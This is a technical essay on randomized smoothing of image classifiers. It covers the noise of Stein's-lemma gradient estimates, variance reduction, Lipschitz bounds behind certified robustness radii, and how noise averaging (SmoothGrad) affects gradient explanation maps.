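Stein's formula is exact on average, but individual samples are extremely noisy. Take a hard classifier at an image where it votes for the class on half of the noisy copies, so p = 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 from every vote leaves the mean of the estimator unchanged, because E[ε] = 0, and reduces its variance. Each sample is then ±ε/(2σ²). Since ‖ε‖² is close to dσ², its squared length is about

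dσ²/(4σ⁴) = d/(4σ²).

Almost all of this is error. The true gradient at p = 1/2 has a squared length of at most 1/(2πσ²), the steepest slope that Gaussian smoothing permits. Averaging N samples divides the squared error by N, so the error falls to the size of the signal at

N = (d/4σ²) / (1/2πσ²) = πd/2.

With Stein's lemma, getting an estimate within about 45 degrees of the true gradient takes about 240,000 samples for a 224-by-224 colour image and about 4,800 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), regardless of the noise level. These are best-case figures because they assume the steepest possible slope. If the true gradient is a tenth as long, the same accuracy takes a hundred times as many samples.

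Mohapatra and colleagues also find that the required number of samples grows linearly with d. They put it at 10 billion for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. Their figures are much higher because they want a high-confidence estimate of the whole vector, which is far stricter than requiring an error no larger than the signal.

The error of a gradient estimate made from outputs alone depends on the dimension d because each evaluation of the network returns one number, which carries information about one random direction out of d. Backpropagation returns d numbers from a single noisy copy. The difference is largest when the logit is exactly linear around the image, because its gradient is the same at every noisy copy and backpropagation recovers it exactly from one. *An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) derives the error of the output-only estimate for the same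 logit. With N Gaussian noise vectors and the clean output subtracted, the squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient.

With 20 copies of an ImageNet photograph, this comes to about 7,500 times, and the estimate is at 89.3 degrees to the true gradient. Pooling all 6,000 copies from a 300-step search would still leave an angle of about 79 degrees, even if the gradient never changed. With the same amount of computation as the 2019 experiment, Stein's formula would therefore have moved the photograph mostly in random directions.

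Backpropagation is sometimes the noisier method. On the ramp of width 0.001 in one dimension, a single backpropagated sample has a variance of about 800, while a single Stein sample, with 1/2 subtracted, has a variance of about 0.36. If the input is instead an image of 150,528 pixel values and f follows the same ramp along one direction only, the squared error of the backpropagated sample is still about 800, because the gradient has no component in the other directions. The Stein sample has noise in every direction, which raises its squared error to about 150,000. For an image of this size, the ramp would have to be nearly 200 times steeper before Stein's formula became less noisy than backpropagation.

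Even in one dimension, Stein's formula tends to be noisier than backpropagation on gentler functions. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022) compares the two estimators on the ReLU function max(x, 0), the most common nonlinearity in image networks. Both converge to the right slope, but the Stein estimate has more variance. At x = 0, a direct calculation gives a variance of 0.25 for one backpropagated sample and 1.25 for one Stein sample.

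The same obstacle arises in other fields. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) describes the score-function estimator as unbiased under quite general assumptions but prone to high variance. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) cites a result by Nesterov and Spokoiny that gradient-free estimates generally slow the optimisation of smooth functions by a factor of order d.

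### Baselines and antithetic pairs

The 1/2 in the calculation above is a baseline, a number subtracted from every output to reduce variance. Petersen and colleagues explain its use with a function f that always equals some large number v. The true gradient is zero, but the average of v·ε/σ² over a finite sample almost never is. Subtracting v from each output removes this error.

Subtracting a baseline reduces error most when the classifier is confident. For hard votes with mean p, the squared error per sample is about pd/σ² without a baseline and p(1 − p)d/σ² with the mean subtracted. The baseline therefore halves the squared error at p = 1/2 and reduces it by a factor of 100 at p = 0.99. For a CIFAR-10 image at p = 0.99, the error falls to the size of the largest possible signal after about 43,000 samples with the baseline and 4.3 million without it.

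The mean is unknown, so it has to be approximated. One option is the network's output on the clean image, which Suh and colleagues use in their setting. Another is the leave-one-out mean, where the average of all the other outputs is subtracted from each one. In a one-dimensional example from Petersen and colleagues, the leave-one-out mean did better near a jump, while the clean output did slightly better where the function was continuous and large. For smoothed classifiers the leave-one-out mean looks safer, because a network's output on a clean image can be far from its average output under heavy noise.

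Antithetic sampling uses each noise vector twice, once with its sign reversed:

(ε/2σ²) · (f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)).

*Stochastic Variational Optimization* (2018) explains the benefit with a Taylor expansion. The subtraction cancels the plain estimator's ε·f(x) term, which averages to zero but adds considerable variance. It also cancels the effect of the function's curvature, which a baseline cannot do.

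But each antithetic pair takes two evaluations, and sometimes the second is wasted. If a hard classifier has a flat boundary running through the image x, a vote of 1 at x + ε guarantees a vote of 0 at x − ε. The reversed copy then adds nothing, and independent copies with a baseline of 1/2 are twice as efficient. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) gives one example in which antithetic pairs do better than subtracting the clean output and one in which they do worse. In experiments by Petersen and colleagues on tasks such as sorting and finding shortest paths, antithetic sampling generally did worse than the other ways of reducing variance. Neither technique removes the factor of d, because each evaluation still returns only one number.

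### The gradient-free attack on smoothed classifiers

Salman and colleagues tried attacking smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with Stein's formula. They noted that the logarithm doesn't change which image minimises the probability of the correct class, so an attacker can drop it and follow an unbiased estimate of ∇f̂_σ. Stein's formula saves time and memory because it needs no backward pass or stored activations, and an attacker can apply it directly to the hard classifier.

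In practice they found this attack "quite weak". The biased plug-in estimator gave their strongest attacks, which stopped improving at around 128 noisy copies. They suspected that the variance of Stein's estimator was too high, but did not measure it. The sample-count calculation supports this suspicion. With 128 copies of a CIFAR-10 image, the estimate is about 81 degrees from the true gradient even in the best case, where p = 1/2 and the slope is as steep as possible.

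Salman and colleagues' test may still have made Stein's formula look worse than it is, because the estimator as they write it has no baseline. A baseline helps most where the classifier is confident, and an attack on a correctly classified image often begins there. An estimator with a baseline would probably still do worse than backpropagation, because it would need tens of thousands of copies at p = 0.99, but they did not report results for one.

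### Certifying the length of the gradient

Stein's formula has been more useful for robustness certificates, where knowing the gradient's length is enough. The standard certified radius depends only on p, the share of votes for the leading class, and assumes the worst base classifier with that share, whose smoothed score falls as steeply as possible. If the actual gradient is shorter than in this worst case, the radius can grow. Levine and colleagues and Mohapatra and colleagues independently derived such second-order certificates in 2020. Both worked with hard votes, so they could not use backpropagation.

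A certificate of this kind needs an upper bound on the length of the gradient. The obvious approach is to estimate the gradient and measure the result, but random error makes any vector longer. At 240,000 samples on an ImageNet photograph, the squared length of the estimate would be about twice the true value, even in the best case. Both groups avoid this by multiplying independent estimates. If ε and ε′ are independent noise vectors, then

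‖∇f̂_σ(x)‖² = (1/σ⁴) E[(ε f(x + ε)) · (ε′ f(x + ε′))],

because the errors in the two factors are unrelated and cancel on average.

The number of samples needed depends heavily on the order of operations. Levine and colleagues average the dot products of separate pairs of samples, which requires a number of samples proportional to d. Mohapatra and colleagues first average each half of the samples, then take a single dot product of the two averages. This compares every sample in one half with every sample in the other, and the required number grows only with √d. By the same best-case estimate as before, the error matches the signal after about 370,000 pairs with the first method and about 1,200 samples in total with the second.

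The certificates improved little. Levine and colleagues tested theirs on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and even there saw no significant gains with fewer than 10 million samples. They then proposed "dipole smoothing", which classifies both x + ε and x − ε and counts how often the two votes agree. This method does not require estimating the gradient or depend explicitly on d, and it gave modest gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Mohapatra and colleagues used 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. They report marginal gains for the ℓ2 radius and larger gains for the ℓ1 radius, which limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) gets its additional information from a second noise distribution instead of the gradient.

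Visualizing the gradient requires estimating its direction as well as its length. This means estimating a value for every pixel, which still takes a lot of computation.

### Shaping the noise

Recent work tries to get better gradient estimates from the same number of evaluations. One approach combines both types of estimator. Suh and colleagues interpolate between them, relying on backpropagation where the function is smooth and on outputs near jumps. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) starts from the straight-through estimator, a popular shortcut that backpropagates through non-differentiable parts of a network as if they were smooth. According to the paper, the shortcut has stayed popular for 13 years because the sounder alternative, estimating gradients from outputs alone, is impractical, since its variance is high unless the sample is large.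 The paper's method therefore adds some information from outputs to the backpropagated estimate, which takes little compute.

Hübotter and colleagues instead improve the choice of random directions. They train networks without backpropagation by perturbing the weights and observing how the loss changes. The gradient for a layer's weights is always a combination of the inputs that layer has just received, so perturbations in other directions are wasted. Their method concentrates the noise on directions that are common among those inputs. Compared with uniform noise, this brought the estimates on small image networks closer to the backpropagated gradient, and the recommended version raised accuracy by 3.5 to 15 percentage points.

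This doesn't carry over directly to input gradients. Hübotter and colleagues estimate gradients with respect to weights, whereas the gradient with respect to pixels need not be a combination of the images that the network receives.

Shaping the noise to resemble photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, could make gradients look perceptually aligned when they are not. If the noise has covariance σ²Σ instead of σ²I, the unmodified Stein formula returns Σ∇f̂_σ(x) instead of the gradient ∇f̂_σ(x). *Boiling Down Uncertainty* notes this effect for its own estimator. A Σ taken from photographs would suppress fine detail and strengthen broad, smooth patterns, so even a gradient of pure static would come out as soft blobs. The general formula of Petersen and colleagues includes the inverse of Σ, which restores the true gradient on average but also amplifies the random error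 in fine detail, where the shaped noise has the least variance.

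## What the Lipschitz bound constrains and what it leaves open

The gradient of a smoothed classifier has a maximum length that depends only on the noise level σ, whichever estimator one uses. This limit, the Lipschitz bound, makes certified radii possible. It also implies that only a large change to an image can change the score much. This suggests an explanation for perceptually aligned gradients, but the explanation also assumes that a person could see and recognise such a change, which does not follow from the bound.

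The theorems are about averaging over noise at prediction time, and they hold with or without noise training.

### A limit on the slope

A function g is L-Lipschitz if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. For a differentiable function, this is the same as saying that the gradient is never longer than L. A small L gives a robustness certificate at once. If the sign of g decides between two classes, the decision can't change within a distance of |g(x)|/L, because g can't reach zero any sooner.

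Smoothing supplies such an L for any base function f with values in [0,1], however erratic f is. Let u be a direction of length 1, and let s = (u·ε)/σ be the noise along that direction in units of σ, so that s is a standard normal variable. By Stein's lemma, the slope of the smoothed function along u is

u·∇f̂_σ(x) = (1/σ) E[s f(x + ε)].

Since f lies between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most E|s|/σ = √(2/π)/σ. The bound holds for every direction u, including that of the gradient, so f̂_σ is √(2/π)/σ-Lipschitz. At σ = 0.5, the constant is 1.60. Salman and colleagues gave this proof in 2019.

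Their constant is twice as large as it needs to be. Replacing s·f with |s| amounts to letting f equal −1 wherever s is negative, but f can't go below 0. E[s·f] is largest when f equals 1 where s is positive and 0 elsewhere, which gives E[max(s, 0)] = 1/√(2π). The constant is therefore 1/(σ√(2π)), or 0.80 at σ = 0.5. Delattre and colleagues obtained this value in 2023 by pairing each noise vector with its mirror image, for which s has the opposite sign. E[s·f] then equals half the average of s times the difference between the two outputs, and that difference is at most 1. They assume that the base network is Lipschitz, but its constant can be arbitrarily large and doesn't enter the result. No smaller constant holds without extra assumptions, because a smoothed step function has exactly this slope at its boundary.

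Delattre and colleagues show that if the base network has a small Lipschitz constant, the smoothed function's constant is lower than both the network's constant and 1/(σ√(2π)), by up to 21%.

### The bound behind the certified radius

A smoothed probability can reach the maximum slope only where it equals one half. Near 0 or 1 it must flatten, since it can't leave [0,1]. A stronger theorem accounts for this flattening: for any f with values in [0,1], Φ⁻¹(f̂_σ(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz.

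To prove it, fix an image x, let p = f̂_σ(x), and let φ be the standard normal density. By the chain rule, the gradient of Φ⁻¹(f̂_σ) is ∇f̂_σ(x) divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). It is therefore enough to show that

E[s f(x + ε)] ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

for every direction u. The base function's outputs over the noise average p, so the task is to find the function with this average that makes the left-hand side largest. Salman and colleagues show that it is a half-space: a function h that equals 1 where s ≥ t and 0 elsewhere, with t = −Φ⁻¹(p) so that h also averages p. Any other f places some of its output outside the half-space, where s is lower. Moving that output inside would raise E[s f] and leave the average unchanged. The same argument fits in one line:

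(s − t)(h − f) ≥ 0 for every noise vector,

because h is at least f where s ≥ t and at most f where s < t. In the expectation, the terms with t cancel, since h and f have the same average, and E[s h] ≥ E[s f] remains. The integral of s·φ(s) from t upwards is φ(t), which equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), and this completes the proof.

The certified radius follows in three lines. Let p_A and p_B be the smoothed probabilities of the leading class A and the runner-up B at x. For any perturbation δ,

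Φ⁻¹(f̂_A(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ,

Φ⁻¹(f̂_B(x + δ)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ,

so A stays ahead of B as long as ‖δ‖ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, this radius is 0.73. The plain Lipschitz bound on f̂_σ certifies only 0.27 with the constant from 2019 and 0.53 with the tightened one. The difference grows as p_A approaches 1, because the radius from Φ⁻¹ grows without limit while the 2019 constant never certifies more than 0.63σ. Salman and colleagues write that the two bounds give the same guarantee when p_A and p_B are close together, but this is true only with the tightened constant and when both probabilities are near one half. With their own constant, the bounds still differ by a factor of two.

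The proof also shows that the gradient's length at probability p is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. At σ = 0.5, this limit falls from 0.80 at p = 0.5 to 0.0067 at p = 0.001.

### A limit on how fast the gradient changes

Averaging over noise also limits how much the gradient can differ between nearby images. Differentiating the Gaussian density twice gives the second derivative of f̂_σ along a direction u:

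(1/σ²) E[(s² − 1) f(x + ε)].

Both E[s² f] and E[f] lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, and the second derivative lies between −1/σ² and 1/σ². The gradients at two images a distance r apart therefore differ by a vector of length at most r/σ². The largest possible second derivative is about 0.48/σ², roughly half the bound of 1/σ², and occurs when f is 1 where |s| > 1 and 0 elsewhere.

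Gradient ascent works only if the gradient at the start of a step is still roughly right at the end of it. Suppose the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance. A step of length r along a gradient g then raises the score by at least

r‖g‖ − Kr²/2,

which is positive for any step shorter than 2‖g‖/K. An ordinary ReLU network has no finite K, because its gradient jumps wherever two linear pieces meet. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, calculate a K for networks with differentiable activation functions and use it to certify robustness. The smoothed score always has a finite K, whatever the activation functions.

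*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) uses this property in training. The paper proves a similar but looser limit, 2M/σ², for the average under noise of any loss between 0 and M. Its method searches for the perturbation that maximises this average loss minus a penalty on distance. With a large enough penalty, the smoothness makes the problem concave, so gradient ascent can find its single peak even though the network has ReLU layers.

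The bound guarantees that a gradient step raises the probability only if the step is short. At σ = 0.5, the Lipschitz bound K on the gradient is about 1.9, so even where the gradient has its maximum length of 0.80, the step must be shorter than about 0.8. At a probability of 0.001, where a targeted search might begin, the limit is about 0.007. Kaur and colleagues used a step size of 0.7. Longer steps may well succeed, because the bound describes the worst base function, not a typical network. But even if every step raises the score, the final image could still look like static.

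### Length without direction

These bounds hold for every base function with values in [0,1], and many such functions have no meaningful gradient. A classifier that predicts "terrier" with the same probability for every image is as robust as a classifier can be, but its gradient is zero everywhere.

A less trivial case is a large network trained on noisy copies of randomly labelled photographs until it has memorised the labels. Its smoothed version obeys the same bounds, with the same constants, as one trained on correct labels, and it can have large certified radii around the memorised photographs. But the photographs labelled "terrier" are now a random mix of subjects, so there is no reason to expect the smoothed network's gradient for that class to show a terrier.

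Shuffling pixels proves that the Lipschitz bound, which limits only the length of a smoothed classifier's gradients, cannot by itself explain why they are perceptually aligned. Given a smoothed classifier whose gradients look like birds, we can build a second one whose base network shuffles the pixels of every image in the same fixed way before passing it to the first base network. Independent Gaussian noise has the same distribution after shuffling, so the second smoothed classifier gives each image the score that the first gives to the shuffled image. At corresponding images, the two have the same gradient lengths and certified radii, but the second classifier's gradients have their pixels scrambled and look like static. No condition on lengths alone can therefore distinguish the two classifiers. They differ in how well they classify real photographs, so an explanation of alignment has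 to take the data into account.

The certificates don't depend on the gradient's direction either. Levine and colleagues point out that using the direction as well as the length would not improve their second-order certificate. Because the noise and the ℓ2 distance are the same in every direction, a gradient that points towards a bird gives the same certificate as one of equal length that points towards static.

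### How far an image has to move

The bound on Φ⁻¹(f̂_σ) does force a change in confidence to cover some distance. Raising a class probability from 0.001 to 0.999 moves Φ⁻¹ from −3.09 to 3.09, a rise of 6.18. At σ = 0.5, the image must therefore move by at least

0.5 × 6.18 = 3.09.

This rules out many of the perturbations that fool ordinary networks, but it does not require a visible change. A change of length 3.09 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image shifts each pixel value by 0.008, or two levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The bound allows a change this faint to take the smoothed classifier from near-certain rejection of a class to near-certain acceptance. On a much smaller CIFAR-10 image, the same length comes to about 14 levels per value and would be much easier to see.

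The images made in 2019 used a budget of 40, about 13 times the minimum of 3.09, so the Lipschitz bound doesn't explain why changes of that size showed fur and feathers. The bound would require a change of length 40 only if σ were about 6.5, which is very large for pixels that range from 0 to 1.

Real smoothed classifiers may need much larger changes than the minimum. The half-space argument shows that a base function reaches the limit only if it has a single flat decision boundary perpendicular to the change, and a trained network presumably doesn't. The extra distance would then come from what the network has learned, not from the bound.

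### The 2019 search climbed a different function

A more basic problem with using the bounds to explain the 2019 images is that they require f to lie in [0,1]. The search followed the gradient of the expected logit, E[z_t(x + ε)], and a logit can be any real number, so the bounds don't apply to the function being maximized.

A network's certified radii from hard smoothing do not determine the length of its expected logit's gradient. If all the logits are multiplied by 1,000, the network's decision on every noisy copy stays the same, and so does every certified radius, but the gradient becomes 1,000 times as long.

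A weaker limit still applies. Because s has mean 0 and variance 1, the slope (1/σ) E[s z_t(x + ε)] is at most the standard deviation of the logit over the noisy copies, divided by σ. If that standard deviation is about 2 and σ = 0.5, the gradient of the average logit has a length of at most about 4. Unlike the limit for probabilities, this one depends on the network and the image, and it is small only if the logit varies little under noise.

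These limits probably had little effect on the images. If all the steps had the same length, as is normal in projected steepest descent, the search used only the gradient's direction, which the Lipschitz bound does not restrict.

The averaged logit has no upper limit, which may be another reason why logits gave the better pictures. Once the averaged probability reaches 0.999, which the bound allows after a distance of 3.09, it can rise by at most 0.001 more, and its gradient must be very small. The averaged logit can keep rising to the edge of the ball as more features of the class appear.

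### Networks whose gradients point towards the other class

A Lipschitz constraint does lead to meaningful gradients in one setting. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) studied networks that are 1-Lipschitz by construction, without noise. No layer can stretch distances, so the whole network can't either. The constraint is only half of their method, and the other half is a training loss from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible.

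For two classes, the network g returns one number, and its sign is the decision. The main part of the loss rewards a large difference between the average of g on one class and its average on the other. A second part penalises images that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The Lipschitz constraint gives the difference a maximum, since without it the network could increase the difference indefinitely by scaling up its output. By a classical duality theorem, the maximum of the main part alone is the smallest average distance that the images of one class must move to turn into those of the other. The full loss corresponds to a modified version of this transport problem.

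The transport plan pairs each image x with a partner y in the other class. At the optimum, g differs between them by the full distance:

g(x) − g(y) = ‖x − y‖.

A 1-Lipschitz function can't change faster than this, so g must fall at the maximum rate all along the straight line from x to y. Its gradient at x is at most 1 long and has a component of 1 along that line, which leaves nothing for any other direction. The gradient therefore points exactly along the line:

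∇g(x) = (x − y)/‖x − y‖.

Moving against the gradient takes x in a straight line to an image of the other class. Serrurier and colleagues also prove that, if the two classes are far enough apart, the nearest adversarial example lies on that line at a distance of exactly |g(x)|. The certificate is then exact, and a single gradient step is enough to reach that example.

The proof applies to the perfect optimum, which no trained network reaches. It also doesn't guarantee natural-looking changes, because the partner y is chosen by pixel distance, and moving in a straight line from one photograph to another blends them so that one shows through the other. Still, the difference between two photographs is real image content, which the Lipschitz bound doesn't guarantee for a smoothed classifier.

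### How well the transport-trained networks did

The experiments support the theory best when there are only two classes. On photographs of faces, with a separate yes-or-no output for each attribute, moving along the gradient opened mouths and added moustaches. To get these pictures, Serrurier and colleagues had to go well past the decision boundary, often by ten times the distance the network's output indicated. On ImageNet, they report that the network doesn't produce significant changes of this kind, and they suggest that a transport plan is hard to define for every pair of 1,000 classes. Using gradient ascent to visualise a class still produced recognisable class features. The smoothed network of 2019 had visibly changed ImageNet photographs, so it gave more convincing pictures on this dataset even though the theory behind it is weaker.

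For ImageNet, they also compared gradient maps with human maps, in which people had marked the parts of photographs that matter for recognising the object. The score is the rank correlation between the two maps, divided by the agreement among people.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 0.33 |
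| ResNet-50 trained to match human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| Transport-trained 1-Lipschitz network | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| Larger transport-trained network | 70.0% | 0.57 |

The transport-trained networks scored highest by a clear margin, though they lost some accuracy. The adversarially trained network scored no higher than the ordinary one, even though adversarial training is the standard way to get perceptually aligned gradients. The comparison uses the absolute value of the gradient, so it measures where the gradient is large and ignores its sign. A high score is therefore weak evidence that following the gradient would generate class content.

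It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the Lipschitz constraint. The transport-trained networks differ from the ordinary ones in their loss, activation functions and normalisation layers as well as their Lipschitz constant. A 1-Lipschitz network trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss would help separate these causes, but Serrurier and colleagues do not include one in their comparison. They mention earlier work that found better explanation scores for 1-Lipschitz networks without the transport loss, but on a narrower set of measures.

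### What carries over to smoothing

Part of the transport argument applies to smoothed classifiers without any change. The function

g(x) = σΦ⁻¹(f̂_σ(x))

is 1-Lipschitz for every base function f, and with two classes |g(x)| is the certified radius. If g rose by the full distance between two images, its gradient would have to point along the line between them, for the same reason as before.

But a smoothed classifier can almost never do this, because the transport solution needs a slope of 1 at nearly every image, in directions that differ from one image to the next. By the half-space argument, g has a slope of exactly 1 at an image only if the base function is a single half-space. Gaussian noise reaches every point of the input space, so this fixes the base function everywhere, and the gradient then has the same direction at every image. Levine and colleagues also conclude from their limit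 on curvature that smoothed classifiers can't approximate every Lipschitz function, whereas some networks with built-in Lipschitz constraints can.

A weaker version of the argument remains, in which g rises by some fraction of the distance. For example, if two photographs are 40 apart, σ = 0.5, and the probability of a class rises from 0.001 at one to 0.999 at the other, then g rises by 3.09. Its average slope along the line between them is 0.077, out of a possible 1. A gradient of length 1 could have this slope while pointing about 86 degrees away from the line. To force the gradient to point along the line, g would have to rise by 40, so the probability would have to start below 10⁻³⁴⁹ and end as close to 1 as it started to 0.

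The training losses differ in the same way. The transport loss keeps falling as the difference between the classes grows, until the constraint prevents further growth. Noise training uses cross-entropy, which also falls as the network becomes more confident on noisy images, but once the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the loss can fall by only about another 0.001. Training therefore does little to push the network toward the maximum slope that the bound allows. If noise training aligns the gradient with image content, it must do so by some means other than pushing the classifier to its Lipschitz limit.

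## Averaging over noise and training on noise

The smoothed network of 2019 differed from the ordinary one in two ways. Cohen and colleagues had trained it on noisy images, and Kaur and colleagues averaged its gradient over noisy copies of the picture. Either could have produced the fur and feathers. Averaging changes only the function whose gradient is taken, not the network's weights. Training on noise changes the weights, so the network has a different gradient even without noise in its input.

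### What averaging does to a fixed network

Suppose that one component of a class score is a wave, sin(ω·x), where ω is a vector with one entry per pixel value. As the image moves in the direction of ω, this component rises and falls, completing a cycle every 2π/‖ω‖ units of distance. Adding noise to the image gives

sin(ω·x + ω·ε) = sin(ω·x) cos(ω·ε) + cos(ω·x) sin(ω·ε).

The number ω·ε is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖ω‖. Its sine averages to zero by symmetry and its cosine averages to exp(−σ²‖ω‖²/2), so

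E[sin(ω·(x + ε))] = exp(−σ²‖ω‖²/2) sin(ω·x).

Averaging over the noise reduces the wave's height without changing its shape. At σ = 0.5, a wave that repeats every 10 units keeps 95% of its height, one that repeats every unit keeps 0.7%, and one that repeats every half unit keeps about three billionths. A change of half a unit, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, shifts each pixel value by about a third of a grey level, so averaging removes swings in the score between images that look identical.

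These swings can dominate the gradient of an ordinary network even when they hardly affect its output, because differentiation multiplies the height of each wave by ‖ω‖. A wave of height 0.01 that repeats every 0.05 units has a slope of up to 1.26, while a wave of height 1 that repeats every 10 units has a slope of up to 0.63. Averaging at σ = 0.5 removes the first wave but only reduces the second's maximum slope to 0.60.

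Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe this in signal-processing terms. Differentiation is a high-pass filter and averaging over noise is a low-pass filter, so together they form a band-pass filter. For waves of equal height, the averaged gradient responds most to those that repeat every 2πσ units, or about 3.1 units at σ = 0.5. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) uses the same analysis to explain why gradient maps of ReLU networks tend to look grainy.

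Smilkov and colleagues observed such fluctuations directly in an ordinary network. They gradually added a random perturbation, too small for a person to notice, to a photograph and plotted the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values. The derivatives changed considerably as the perturbation grew, although the network classified every image correctly.

### Frequency in the space of images

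The frequency ω describes how fast the score changes as the whole image changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn against confusing it with fine detail within an image. The damping factor depends only on the length of ω, not on how its entries are arranged over the image.

Suppose a score varies slowly with the strength of a fine checkerboard pattern, so that the entries of ω alternate between 0.001 and −0.001. On a 224-by-224 colour image, ‖ω‖ is about 0.39, and at σ = 0.5 the wave keeps 98% of its height after averaging. Its gradient is still a checkerboard. If a score instead varies rapidly with overall brightness, with every entry of ω equal to 0.03, the pattern has no fine detail, but ‖ω‖ is about 11.6 and averaging reduces the wave to less than a ten-millionth of its height. Blurring the gradient map would do the opposite, erasing the checkerboard and keeping the uniform pattern. If an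 averaged map looks less grainy, the grain must have differed from one noisy copy to the next and cancelled.

Changing σ can even reverse the sign of a pixel's gradient. Suppose changing a pixel by t changes the score by 0.2 sin(10t) − sin(t). The slope at t = 0 is +1, but averaging at σ = 0.5 turns it into −0.88. Both values are correct, because a tiny increase in the pixel raises the score while an increase of 0.5 lowers it. Mehrpanah and colleagues study a related method that averages squared gradients. They prove that its maps at different noise levels can contradict each other, and they show maps of a ResNet-50 that differ visibly with the settings.

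Averaging squared gradients over noise does not in general make rapid waves die out, although their formula predicts that it does. Damping requires positive and negative slopes to cancel, which squared slopes cannot do because they are never negative. For a single rapid wave, the average squared slope approaches ‖ω‖²/2 as σ grows, so a rapid wave still dominates. The damping factor is safe to use only for averages that keep the sign of the slope, such as the gradient of a smoothed classifier.

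### A linear classifier keeps its static

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image cannot remove grain that every gradient shares. The simplest case is a linear score, z(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w at every image, so the average is also w, whatever the noise level. If w looks like static, so does the smoothed classifier's gradient.

Averaging over noise also leaves the gradient of a quadratic score unchanged. This gradient varies linearly with the image, so the changes caused by ε and −ε cancel. Averaging has an effect only where the gradient varies nonlinearly.

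Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad's map of a linear function is proportional to the function's weights. They treat this as a sanity check that a good explanation method should pass. If a linear classifier's weights look like static, the map will too, and it will correctly show what the classifier computes. Averaging therefore cannot explain perceptual alignment by itself. The base network's gradients must already have something recognisable in common across the noisy copies.

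Training on noise does change a linear model, because with a squared loss it is equivalent to penalizing the size of the weights.

### SmoothGrad on an ordinary network

SmoothGrad applies the backpropagation estimator to a network that may have been trained without noise. Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise levels that correspond to σ between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the 0.5 used in the 2019 experiment.

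In a visual inspection of 200 randomly sampled images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than the raw gradient. The improvement was greatest where the object stood against a uniform background. For photographs containing two objects, such as a cat and a dog, subtracting the map for one class from the map for the other separated the objects better with SmoothGrad than with the other methods tested. The best noise level varied from image to image.

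These results suggest that much of the noise in an ordinary network's gradient varies between nearby inputs, so averaging can remove it, unlike the noise in a linear model's gradient, which is the same at every input. They do not show that following the averaged gradient would make an image look like a cat, because the ImageNet maps discard the gradient's sign.

A short comparison near the end of the paper is its most useful part for separating the two operations. Smilkov and colleagues trained networks with and without noise, and computed maps with and without averaging, for both handwritten digits and Inception. This is the full two-by-two design that the 2019 study lacks. Training on noise made the maps cleaner even without averaging. The two effects appeared to add up, and combining both operations gave the most coherent maps. But the comparison rests on a few maps judged by eye, and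 the paper does not give the training noise level, so it cannot show which operation contributes more.

SmoothGrad is still used with much the same settings. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) average over 50 copies with 10% noise to make heatmaps "more visually appealing".

### The same map from a local linear fit

Another family of explanation methods does not compute gradients. The best known, LIME, makes altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each and fits a simple model to those outputs. Agarwal and colleagues study a simplified version, C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear function to the outputs by ordinary least squares. C-LIME omits LIME's distance weights and its penalty on complex explanations.

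With noise of the same covariance Σ, C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same vector as the number of copies grows:

Σ⁻¹ Cov(a, f(a)), where a = x + ε.

When Σ = σ²I, this is the smoothed gradient as given by Stein's lemma. The theorem applies to any Gaussian noise, regardless of how the network was trained.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence of C-LIME and SmoothGrad on small networks with 2, 11 or 15 input features, where the two methods largely agreed after about 100 samples. Photographs are much harder for C-LIME because they have many more features, and the paper's bound on the number of samples C-LIME needs grows slightly faster than the number of features. For SmoothGrad, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The reason for this difference is the same as for Stein's estimator.

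The extra clarity of the averaged map is therefore more than cosmetic. But the map describes the network's behaviour on noisy images, and an ordinary network may behave quite differently on the clean photograph. This may matter little at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 0.5 almost every noisy copy is unlike anything an ordinary network saw in training.

### Sharper maps and faithful maps

Whether an averaged map is faithful depends on which classifier it is meant to explain. If people use the smoothed classifier, the averaged gradient is the gradient of that classifier's score. If they use the ordinary network and average only to make the map, the map shows the gradient of a different function.

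Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare their maps against and judged coherence by eye. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that people may then adjust the noise level until the map shows what they expected to see. They propose instead choosing σ with a formula, to capture as much information about the classifier as possible, and state that a person might not consider this information relevant.

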